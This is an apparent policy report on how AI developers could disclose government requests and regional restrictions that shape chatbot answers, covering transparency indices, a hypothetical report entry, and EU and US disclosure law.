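The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* is more helpful for deciding what counts as government influence. It distinguishes binding rules and court orders, non-binding standards, investment, procurement, and diffuse or informal interventions such as "jawboning", in which officials pressure a company without using formal powers. Any of these could affect the infrastructure behind AI, the development of a model or its deployment.

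Removal reports mostly cover binding orders, which leaves out governments that influence a model by paying for it. Suppose the UAE did want its version of ChatGPT to follow a political line, as Semafor's unnamed source claimed. It could make this a product requirement in the contract, and OpenAI could then truthfully report that the UAE had not asked it to remove anything. A report on models therefore needs to include contracts as well as orders.

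*Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes transparency reports for foundation models, which are large models that companies can use as the basis for many products. Drawing on the successes and failures of social media reporting, the paper recommends that outsiders decide what the reports contain, that all companies use the same format, and that companies explain their methods and give enough context to interpret the figures. The confusion over Google's and Yahoo's compliance rates shows why this matters. However, the proposed contents come from an existing list of 100 indicators, mainly about how companies build, test and distribute models, so the paper is a better guide to the format of a report than to what it should include about governments.

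*"That Violates My Policies"*, a 2025 report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared AI laws in six jurisdictions and examined major developers' policies and their models' answers to controversial prompts. Company rules are relevant here because broad, vague rules give governments less reason to complain. Two developers could both report no requests from a country's government, one because its rules already blocked criticism of the president and the other because officials had never noticed its chatbot.

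### What the Transparency Index measures

The same 100 indicators were the basis of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) substantially revised the list and scored 13 developers. One indicator, "regional policy variations", covers whether a developer discloses regional differences in its acceptable-use policy, which governs what users may do, or in its policy on how the model behaves. None of the 100 indicators covers government requests to change a model's answers.

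The regional indicator is one of five in a group on acceptable use. Anthropic scored 100% for this group, so it earned the regional point. Meta's 40% came from the two points that all 13 companies earned for stating who may use the model and for what, so it missed the regional point. Google scored 80%, and OpenAI and xAI scored 60% each. Google therefore earned two of the remaining three points, and OpenAI and xAI earned one each, but the group scores don't show whether the regional point was among them.

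A good score here is weak evidence of how a model treats different countries. In the Oversight Board's study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap between its rates for restrictive and permissive countries, of the eight models for which the Board gave both. A developer can accurately disclose how its policies vary by region without knowing that its model is more cautious about Thailand than about Chile.

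Other indicators cover information that a report on government influence would need. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists OpenAI's scores. OpenAI earned the point for publishing a log of changes to its models, as did every other company. It earned no points for usage by country or its five largest government contracts, because it disclosed neither. Without usage figures, readers could not tell whether 40,000 restricted answers in a country were a large share of that country's total. The indicator on contracts lets a developer omit any contract whose existence it has agreed to keep secret, so a company could earn the point without disclosing a secret contract for a politically adapted chatbot.

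Overall, Anthropic scored 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta around 30 and xAI 14. The average across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but Wan and colleagues had made several indicators stricter and introduced 55 new ones, so the averages aren't directly comparable. The fall in participation is easier to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers had to compile the information on Anthropic and xAI themselves.

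### What companies publish now

Developers report on some government requests, mostly those for user data. When the police ask OpenAI for a suspect's conversations, the request can seriously affect that person's privacy, but it doesn't change the answers anyone else gets. A request to change a model's outputs may involve no personal data and still affect every user in a country.

OpenAI has published half-yearly counts of government requests for user data, and Anthropic has also reported on such requests. Neither appears to publish a count of government requests to change what its models say. A reader who finds "government requests" on a developer's website could easily mistake a report about user data for one about model behaviour.

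A report required by European law may be the closest thing to a removal report for a chatbot. Anthropic publishes reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act, the first covering May to December 2025. The Act also requires a count of official orders against illegal content. But Anthropic states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. An order to take down something a user had shared would fit this kind of report much better than a request to change how Claude discusses an election.

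Google's voluntary report on removal requests covers many of its products and could include requests about Gemini. However, Google does not appear to publish a separate figure for Gemini's answers, and its categories for items removed or left up would not describe a change to the model. Meta's figures on local-law restrictions cover content on its social networks, and neither Meta nor xAI appears to publish equivalent figures for its chatbot. X reports on posts and accounts, which could include Grok's public posts. The published system messages show Grok's instructions but not whether a government asked for any of them.

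Some of these companies may have received very few requests to change their models. A report would still be useful, because a company that reported no requests would be making a claim that employees or officials could contradict. At present, outsiders can't tell whether the lack of figures means that there were no requests or that nobody published them.

### A specimen entry

The following hypothetical entry extends the gay-rights example to an invented "Country B". The law, authority, dates and figures are also invented.

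| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Country | Country B |
| Authority | Ministry of Communications; written order, not reviewed by a court |
| Legal basis | Public Morals Act, section 14, which bans "promoting" homosexuality |
| What the authority asked for | No information about same-sex relationships, in any language |
| What the developer did | Complied in part: withholds campaign material and descriptions of campaigns; keeps legal, historical and health information |
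| Topic | Campaigns for gay rights |
| Layer changed | Output filter, for users in Country B only; no change to training |
| Products | Consumer chatbot on the web and in the app; not the API or the schools version |
| Dates | Order received 3 March 2027; filter active from 20 March 2027; next review 20 September 2027 |
| User notice | "This answer leaves out information about campaigns, because of section 14 of the Public Morals Act"; shown 41,300 times by 30 June |
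| Measured effect, restricted topic | Information withheld in 4% of 400 test answers before the change and 71% after; no change outside Country B |
| Measured effect, neighbouring topics | Information withheld in 3% of 400 test answers before and 11% after; no change outside Country B |
| Appeal | Developer has challenged the order in court; users can report a wrongly restricted answer (212 reports, 37 upheld) |

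The most informative figures are those for neighbouring topics, such as marriage law and advice about HIV. The developer decided to keep this information available, but the filter withheld something in 32 more of the 400 test answers than before. If many of those answers were about HIV, the restriction would be affecting people's health, and a count of orders or notices would not show this.

A tester outside the company could check most of this by putting the same questions to the chatbot in Canada and to the schools version, where, according to the entry, there should be no extra omissions. To compare behaviour before and after the change, the developer would have to keep the model itself constant. Stanford CRFM recorded that OpenAI already offers businesses using its API dated versions of its models that stay frozen. A chatbot developer could run both tests on the same frozen version, with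 the filter off and then on.

The layer field shows how easily the developer could undo the restriction. A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon, but a restriction added in post-training might also affect other countries and later models, and an entry that said "post-training" would let readers know to ask about this. The product field would reveal gaps like the one in OpenAI's promises. If the developer had also changed the schools version, it would need a second entry, even if it made the change to win a contract rather than to obey an order.

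The same form works for changes a developer makes without a government request. The developer would write "none" under "authority" and give the risk of a fine under section 14 as its reason. The report would then show anticipatory compliance, provided that the developer was honest about its motive. It would also include requests the developer refused, with "layer" and "measured effect" left blank.

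Restrictions that a model learned by accident don't fit the form, since they have no start date, authority or legal basis. The report would need a separate table for them, with regular test results by country and language.

### Secrecy orders and retaliation

Companies have partly solved the problem of secrecy orders for user data by reporting the number of secret national-security requests in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, as American law allows. A developer could likewise publish one total for all countries and add the details when an order expires. Where the law allows, it could also disclose a restriction without disclosing the order behind it, stating that its chatbot withholds information about a certain subject in Country B and that the developer can't explain why. Under a similar rule in the Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues generally gave a company the point if a contract prevented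 it from disclosing something, as long as the company was clear about the obligation.

Neither method works if the law prohibits any hint that the restriction exists. The developer can then report only confidentially, preferably to an auditor outside the country. But confidential reporting could easily become the norm even for information that no law keeps secret. The Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot create the trust that public disclosure can. Developers should have to name the law that prevents publication before they report confidentially.

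Retaliation is a more serious worry because it can hurt people. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their stores, reportedly after the authorities threatened to prosecute local employees. A government that dislikes an entry in a transparency report could make similar threats, or block the chatbot and leave people with a more heavily censored local one.

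Delaying publication would help, since a company could move its staff first. If several developers used the same form and published on the same day, no single company would stand out as the critic. An independent body could publish the entries for them, as Lumen does with removal demands. However, a six-month delay would make the report useless to voters if the restriction began a month before an election. For elections, it would be better to publish the subject of the restriction immediately and the name of the authority later. Even that might be too dangerous in some countries, and the developer would then have to decide whether to offer a restricted service there at all.

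### Evasion and trade secrets

A useful entry can name the law, the subject and the type of filter without revealing which words trigger the filter or which languages it covers poorly. Developers can fairly object to publishing those details, which would help someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent get around the safety rules. In the most dangerous fields, the developer could publish only a broad category and give the test results to an auditor.

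Some evidence suggests that companies can balance transparency with security. Eight of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index disclosed the measures they use to prevent theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues believe that this level of detail does little or no harm to security. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

People in Country B might also use the report to evade the restriction, for instance by connecting through another country. The government would object, but this is not a safety problem in the same sense. Governments often describe political restrictions as security measures, so an auditor should check whether an entry filed under "security" concerns weapons or criticism of the army.

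The trade-secret objection is weaker for most fields in the specimen. A competitor learns almost nothing, for example, from knowing that a developer uses an output filter in Country B. Some companies disclose far more. IBM earned every point in the Index for information about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, and scored 95 overall. It may have had less to lose, since it put the model's total cost at about $10 million, far less than the leading developers spend. It also sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask for such information.

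Contracts are harder to disclose because the price, the technical design and the political conditions may all be in one confidential document. A developer could keep the price and technical design secret and still disclose that a government version exists, who uses it and which subjects it restricts. If a government insisted on hiding even that from the public who would use the product, commercial confidentiality would be a poor reason for the developer to agree.

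### Recording informal pressure

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might break the state's consumer-protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies shaped them. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to give a ranking.

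The letters were formal demands for documents, not orders to change an answer, so a report limited to removal requests would omit them. Yet they gave all four companies a reason to be more careful about questions that might embarrass the president, and Microsoft's experience suggests that refusing to answer did not protect a company.

A company that wanted to report the letters would have trouble saying whether they had changed its chatbot's behaviour. Suppose the chatbot stopped ranking presidents two months later. The company might have given in to Bailey, or it might have decided long before the letter arrived that such rankings were a bad idea. Listing the change as a response to the letter could be wrong, but omitting the letter would leave readers without a plausible explanation.

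The best solution is probably to record officials' contacts and the developer's changes separately. The developer would log every communication in which an official complained about particular answers, asked for different ones or threatened consequences. Six months later, it would state whether it had changed any rule, system message, filter or training goal on that subject. Readers could then see whether a change followed a contact, without the developer having to admit that the contact caused it. The log would leave out routine questions from officials because they would soon make it too long to use.

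Bailey's letters are an easy case because he publicised them himself. The log would matter more for private calls and meetings, but there it depends on employees writing down what an official said and on managers not discouraging them. An auditor could compare the log with calendars and emails, and protection for whistleblowers would make it riskier to leave a call out. But the log would not cover a fifth developer that received no letter, but read about the other four and told its model to avoid the subject. That change would appear in the developer's report only if it listed the change as a restriction and admitted why it had made it.

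## What must be disclosed under European Union law?

European Union law does not clearly require a chatbot to tell its users when a law or a government request has changed an answer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates services that carry other people's information, such as social networks and search engines, and most of its disclosure duties concern what those services do to that information. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, but most of the documents it requires go to regulators or to businesses that build on a model. The Digital Services Act contains the duty that best fits regional variation: the largest services must assess the risks of their own systems, including risks specific to one region or language. From January 2027 that duty will apply to ChatGPT, though perhaps only to its search function.

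### A deleted post and a missing fact

Suppose a campaigner in an EU country posts on a social network about a pending court case on gay rights, and the network deletes the post because it considers it illegal or against its rules. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the network must send the campaigner a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or rule, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to appeal. Where relevant, it must also state which countries the restriction covers and how long it lasts. If a court or ministry ordered the removal, Article 17 does not apply, but Article 9 requires the network to tell the campaigner about the order, the reasons for it and its territorial scope.

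Suppose the campaigner's neighbour asks a chatbot what gay-rights groups want to change, and the answer leaves out the same court case because of the same law. Article 17 does not entitle the neighbour to a statement of reasons, because it covers restrictions on information that users provide, and the chatbot generated this answer itself. The same limit affects much of the Act, which defines "content moderation" as action against illegal or rule-breaking material that users provide.

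Extending Article 17 to generated text might not help the neighbour either, because the article protects people who publish something. When the campaigner's post disappears from the social network, the campaigner's followers get no statement. A chatbot user who receives an incomplete answer is in the same position as those followers.

A chatbot's users provide some information, including their questions, uploaded files and the custom versions of ChatGPT that they publish for others. If OpenAI deleted a custom version or suspended an account over its owner's prompts, Article 17 would require it to give reasons, provided that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service. An ordinary refusal to answer is less likely to require reasons because it does not remove the user's question.

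### Host, platform or search engine?

The duties that apply to a chatbot depend on its legal category. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as a social network does. An online search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites. The Act calls search engines intermediary services but does not state whether they are also hosting services.

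In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services because modern ones store queries to personalise results. They classify ChatGPT as a hybrid: a search engine that stores prompts and has some platform features, especially in its custom versions. They point out that legislators considered a separate category for search engines and rejected it. Their argument is weakest on the requirement that storage happen at the user's request, since someone who types a query mainly wants an answer. Even if ChatGPT is a host, the information it stores for the neighbour is the question, so Article 17 would still not cover an omission from the answer.

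ChatGPT is more likely to count as a search engine when it searches the web. Recital 119 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding rules, describes a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into a single answer as a possible search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of ChatGPT queries that use search.

The case is harder when ChatGPT answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this serves the same purpose as search, and that a model's stored knowledge works somewhat like a search engine's index. But the legal definition requires a search of websites, which the model does not perform in this case. Since ChatGPT's searches are triggered automatically, two users could ask the same question and get answers with different legal status.

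### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone in the six months to March 2026. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gave OpenAI four months to comply with the extra duties. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status.

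The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. This settles the category for now, but it is still unclear how much of the product the duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service. However, very large services must also assess their "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

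The argument seems strong for restrictions that OpenAI trains into a model. If the same model writes answers with and without search, a tendency to omit court cases would affect both, and OpenAI could hardly assess one kind of answer without examining the other. A filter that applied only to answers without search would be easier to leave out of the assessment.

The Commission designated Google Search, Bing and X before ChatGPT, so AI features inside those services can come under the services' existing duties. Claude has not been designated. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, written before ChatGPT's designation, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) criticised the rules for treating embedded and standalone chatbots differently even when people used them for the same purpose.

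### Terms, orders and the public database

| Duty in the Digital Services Act | Who must comply | Does it cover the chatbot's own answer? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and restrictions (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Not clearly | The public |
| Counts of official orders (Article 15) | All intermediary services except small firms | Probably only in unusual cases | The public |
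| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | No | The user whose content the service restricted |
| Database of reasons (Article 24) | Online platforms except small firms | No | The public |
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes for ChatGPT search; uncertain for plain chat | Regulators, then the public in edited form |
| Data access (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, for relevant risks in the EU | Regulators and eligible researchers |
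| Extra reports (Article 42) | Very large platforms and search engines | Mainly through the risk assessment | The public, with possible deletions |

Article 14 requires a service to explain in its terms and conditions how it restricts information that users provide, including its use of algorithms. The article would arguably apply if OpenAI used a filter to block the neighbour's question before it reached the model, because OpenAI would be restricting information from a user. It would be much less likely to apply if the filter blocked the model's answer instead, though the neighbour might see the same refusal.

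Search results may be another exception. The Act's definition of a user includes anyone who uses a service to make information accessible, which could include a website's owner. If OpenAI removed a campaign group's site from ChatGPT's search results because the site broke a law or OpenAI's terms, OpenAI might have to explain that kind of restriction in its terms. If OpenAI left the site available but trained the model to ignore the group, the site's owner would have a weaker argument.

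Article 15 is the closest EU equivalent to the voluntary removal reports that Google and others publish. Services must report how many orders they receive from member states' authorities, sorted by country and type of illegal content, and the median time they took to act. Very large services must do this every six months. But these reports cover only orders from EU countries, so they would omit a demand from Turkey or the United Arab Emirates, as well as a minister's informal complaint.

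Orders to change a model fit this count as badly as they fit voluntary removal reports, because an Article 9 order to remove illegal content must identify specific items. Article 15 may cover other types of order, but the report it requires is about content moderation, which the Act limits to users' material. So OpenAI could plausibly leave out an order to stop ChatGPT from discussing a court case. If it included the order, readers would learn the country and the type of illegal content, but not what OpenAI had changed.

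Under Article 24, platforms must send every statement of reasons to the Commission's public database. Researchers can therefore examine individual decisions, not just totals. However, the database depends on Article 17, so it has no entries for omissions from generated answers, and platforms need not submit removals that an authority ordered. As a search engine, ChatGPT has no clear duty to contribute, except perhaps for the custom versions that users publish.

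### Risks specific to a region or language

Article 34 avoids the problem of who provided the information. It requires very large services to assess systemic risks in the EU that come from their design, functioning or use, including their algorithms. The listed risks include harm to freedom of information, media pluralism, non-discrimination, public debate and elections. The assessments must also consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state.

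OpenAI should therefore consider whether ChatGPT describes an EU country's government more favourably in that country's language than in English. Waight and colleagues found this pattern in languages spoken mainly in countries with less press freedom. OpenAI should also consider whether ChatGPT's filters block more lawful political questions in Hungarian than in German. Article 34 covers such differences whether they are ordered or accidental, because they would be risks in either case.

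However, the article does not list required tests or define how large a difference must be to count as systemic. A company might run thousands of matched prompts in all 24 official EU languages, or it might run no tests and write only a general statement about linguistic diversity. The independent auditor and the Commission would have to decide whether the company had done enough. The duty covers only risks in the EU, so a version of ChatGPT available only in the UAE would fall outside it.

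A very large service must also assess a new feature before release if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The Commission is examining whether this rule required X to assess the risks before adding features of the chatbot Grok. It opened the investigation in January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images. The same argument could apply to a localized version of ChatGPT that changed political answers for millions of people.

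After assessing a risk, the company must take reasonable steps to reduce it. Article 35 suggests measures such as testing algorithms and giving users more information in the interface. An in-response notice would be one way to give users that information, but OpenAI could choose another measure if it dealt with the risk effectively.

### What the public will learn, and when

OpenAI must complete its first assessment by the time the extra duties begin in January 2027, but the public will probably wait much longer to read it. Under Article 42, a company has up to three months after receiving its independent audit, which is due at least once a year, to publish the assessment results. If the first audit arrives at the end of 2027 or early in 2028, OpenAI could publish as late as spring 2028. The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can ask for the supporting documents earlier.

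The published version may also omit confidential information, or details that could harm users, public security or the service's own security. OpenAI would have to send regulators the complete report and explain what it had removed. A company might be able to withhold the subject of a political restriction by arguing that disclosing it would undermine public security.

Article 42 requires very large services to publish their average monthly users in each member state. This will at least partly fill one gap that the Transparency Index found in OpenAI's disclosures, though OpenAI's figures may cover only ChatGPT search.

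A service labelled as a search engine also has to disclose less about how its moderation performs in different languages. Very large platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each official language in which they use it. Search engines must report error rates for automated moderation, but not by language. A language breakdown could show whether a filter makes more mistakes in Estonian than in French.

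### Researchers' access and the X decision

Article 40 could give researchers internal evidence that outside tests cannot. Approved researchers can ask for a very large service's data if they are studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. In OpenAI's case, Coimisiún na Meán would decide whether to approve the researchers and send the request to the company.

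A researcher might request the number of times each filter fired in each member state, or the system messages that ChatGPT used in different countries. These records would let the researcher check whether an extra refusal came from a filter, an instruction or the model itself. If OpenAI did not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, it could ask the regulator to change the request. It would have to suggest another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator would decide.

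Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, is already using Article 40 for a similar project, which investigates whether Google's AI-written search summaries harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. If its request produces useful data, that will be good evidence that researchers can use Article 40 to study AI answers as well as posts.

Researchers, including those outside universities, have a separate right to data that is publicly accessible in a service's interface. The Commission enforced this right in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaking three transparency duties. It found that X had obstructed researchers, partly through terms that banned them from collecting public data independently. The other breaches concerned X's repository of advertisements and its misleading blue "verified" marks. X has challenged the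 decision in court.

The decision suggests that a company cannot use its terms to cancel the right of access. This could matter for testing ChatGPT, because a large test of the real product would have to extract answers automatically, which OpenAI's terms prohibit. But OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers are not publicly accessible, since each is shown to one user, whereas X's posts are visible to many people. No decision appears to have settled the question.

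Fines under the Digital Services Act totalled €870 million by the end of August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, and a single fine can be as high as 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. None appears to have been for failing to disclose why a chatbot's answer differed between countries.

### What the AI Act tells users

Çetin and colleagues distinguish between moderating a model's behaviour, mostly before release, and moderating its content with filters and similar tools afterwards. They associate the AI Act with the first and the Digital Services Act with the second. The AI Act requires some of the disclosures about training that the Digital Services Act mostly lacks, but few of them reach users.

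Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the main duties towards the public. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, sound and video so that it can be detected as artificial. Organisations that use AI to create deepfakes must disclose this. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

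These rules concern the origin of an answer, not its completeness. A chatbot that identified itself as an AI and marked all its text as machine-generated could still leave out the court case without breaking Article 50. A ministry that published unreviewed AI text about a new law would have to disclose the use of AI, but not that it had instructed the model to favour the government.

### Documents about the model

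Article 53 requires four things from developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Two are at least partly public: a summary of the training data, which developers must publish, and a policy for complying with copyright law. The other two are technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for businesses that build on the model. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements.

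The regulators' version contains much more about how the developer shaped the model. It must cover the main design choices, the training methods, what the model optimises for, where its data came from and how the developer looked for bias. A developer that trained a model to avoid criticising a government would struggle to describe its design choices accurately without mentioning this. But developers have to provide this documentation only when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and these bodies must protect trade secrets.

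Businesses that deploy the model get less detail, but the Act requires enough for them to understand its capabilities and limitations. A built-in refusal to discuss a government could reasonably count as a limitation. If so, the developer should disclose the refusal to a German newspaper that uses the model in its chatbot. Article 53 gives the newspaper's readers no right to this information, so they would depend on the newspaper to tell them.

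The public summary of training data could reveal one source of regional differences. Under the Commission's template, developers list the web domains from which they collected the most content, normally the top 10%. The list might include a state broadcaster, but most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found was on other sites, which the summary might not list.

These documents also describe the model more than the local product. Documentation for the model behind OpenAI's Estonian student pilot can be complete without mentioning the instructions OpenAI added for the curriculum. The AI Act also does not fill every gap that the Digital Services Act leaves. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* points out that the two sets of duties do not fully match, and companies have to work out where they overlap.

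### What the Code of Practice asks about intended behaviour

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to asking for a model specification. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025, and developers can sign it as one way to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each such model that includes:

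- the principles the developer intends the model to follow
- how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions
- the subjects on which it should refuse instructions
- its system prompt, the Code's name for the system message.

This disclosure would be demanding for a model with a political restriction. If a developer intended its model to refuse questions about a court case, the developer would have to list that subject. A deliberate omission would not be a refusal, but it might follow from one of the principles. A restriction could still go unreported if the developer put it in a separate output filter, or in a local version's system message that differed from the system message it submitted.

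The report goes to the AI Office, and the public may never see the relevant part. The Code's signatories promise to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long accounts of how they intend their models to behave, so for them the Code's main benefit may be that officials can compare the public version with the confidential one. If the two differed on a country or a subject, the AI Office would have a good reason to investigate.

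It may not look for such disagreements, because the safety chapter focuses on other risks. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A model that covertly promoted a government might count as manipulative, but a tendency to omit awkward facts in one language might not seem serious enough.

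The Code also does not bind every developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission how it does so, but it does not have to use the Code's list of intended refusals.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have used these powers to examine regional variation. A journalist who suspects that a model treats one country's government more gently than others can report this to the AI Office, but has no right under the Act to see any response the developer gives the Office.

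## What must be disclosed in the United States and elsewhere?

No US law appears to require a developer to tell the public how a chatbot's answers vary by country, or which governments asked for a change. The closest equivalent is in government purchasing, where agencies buying a language model can ask whether the vendor altered it for another government, but the answer goes to the agency rather than the public. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed treating some hidden alterations as consumer deception. The main state laws on advanced AI deal with catastrophic risks. China requires developers to restrict political content and report their safeguards to the state, while Singapore has a voluntary information card for users.

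### What federal agencies can ask a vendor

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers the large language models that federal agencies buy. Those models must answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

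Because of that last exception, a vendor can meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure. According to PolicyRisk, it can disclose the model's system message, specifications, evaluations or other documents that show the model's ideological judgments. A vendor could sell a model with a political slant if the documents made the slant clear. But the users of a model that an agency buys are often federal employees, so disclosing the slant to them doesn't necessarily make it public.

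In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo requires them to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. A vendor could supply all four without mentioning regional variation.

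An agency that wants more can also ask about:

- system-level prompts
- the types of output that filters restrict
- any training or development outside the United States, and in which country
- changes made to comply with "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government"
- in some cases, benchmark scores in several languages.

Answers to these questions would fill in much of the specimen entry for Country B. They would also cover American states, since a state is a government other than the federal one. However, the word "regulation" does not cover informal requests, such as a phone call from a minister. Agencies decide whether to ask the questions, and Vought's memo exempts national security systems. The memo expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

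### From guidance to contract clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has proposed making one of these optional questions a contractual duty. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. Burr & Forman's legal alert *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* quotes the draft's requirement that vendors disclose any changes made to comply with a "non-U.S. federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework". That wording could mean foreign governments only, or every government except the US federal one. Burr & Forman took the broader reading, which would include state laws as well as the EU's AI Act. The June draft kept similar wording and gave vendors 30 days after winning a contract to report such changes (Pullin, Kramarczyk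 and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that vendors must now disclose whether a model has been changed at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. Because the clause now also covers requests, a vendor would have to disclose a change the developer made in response to a foreign ministry's informal letter, even if the letter was not binding. By MeriTalk's description, vendors no longer have to disclose changes made to comply with American state laws. It is unclear whether a vendor must describe a change or only confirm that there was one.

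The duty covers only the model that the agency is buying. A restriction trained into a model shared with a customer in Country B would count as a change to the agency's model, but an output filter on a separate version for Country B would not. Resellers may not know whether the model they sell has been changed. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor using another company's model may depend on that company for information about foreign governments' changes.

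The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a different clause. On request, vendors must describe the "system prompts and safety policies that materially affect model behavior". They must also give advance notice of major changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of answers. The clause doesn't cover other governments' rules, so an official might find an instruction to avoid a subject without learning who wanted it.

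None of these documents requires the vendor or the agency to publish the answers. The June draft of GSA's clause even let vendors withhold trade secrets from the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A journalist could request the records from an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts confidential commercial information, and vendors would probably argue that their system messages qualify.

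The procurement rules also let the government make requests that nobody has to report. If Energy officials find systematic bias, they can require the vendor to fix it, including by adjusting the model. GSA softened its own neutrality rules after industry criticism. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

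A vendor might respond to such a test by changing the model it also offers to the public. Ordinary users would then get different answers because of a government request, and these rules would not require anyone to tell them.

### Hidden steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection law, so it could act on behalf of ordinary users. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* explains that a company deceives consumers under this section if a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable person and affect their decisions about a product.

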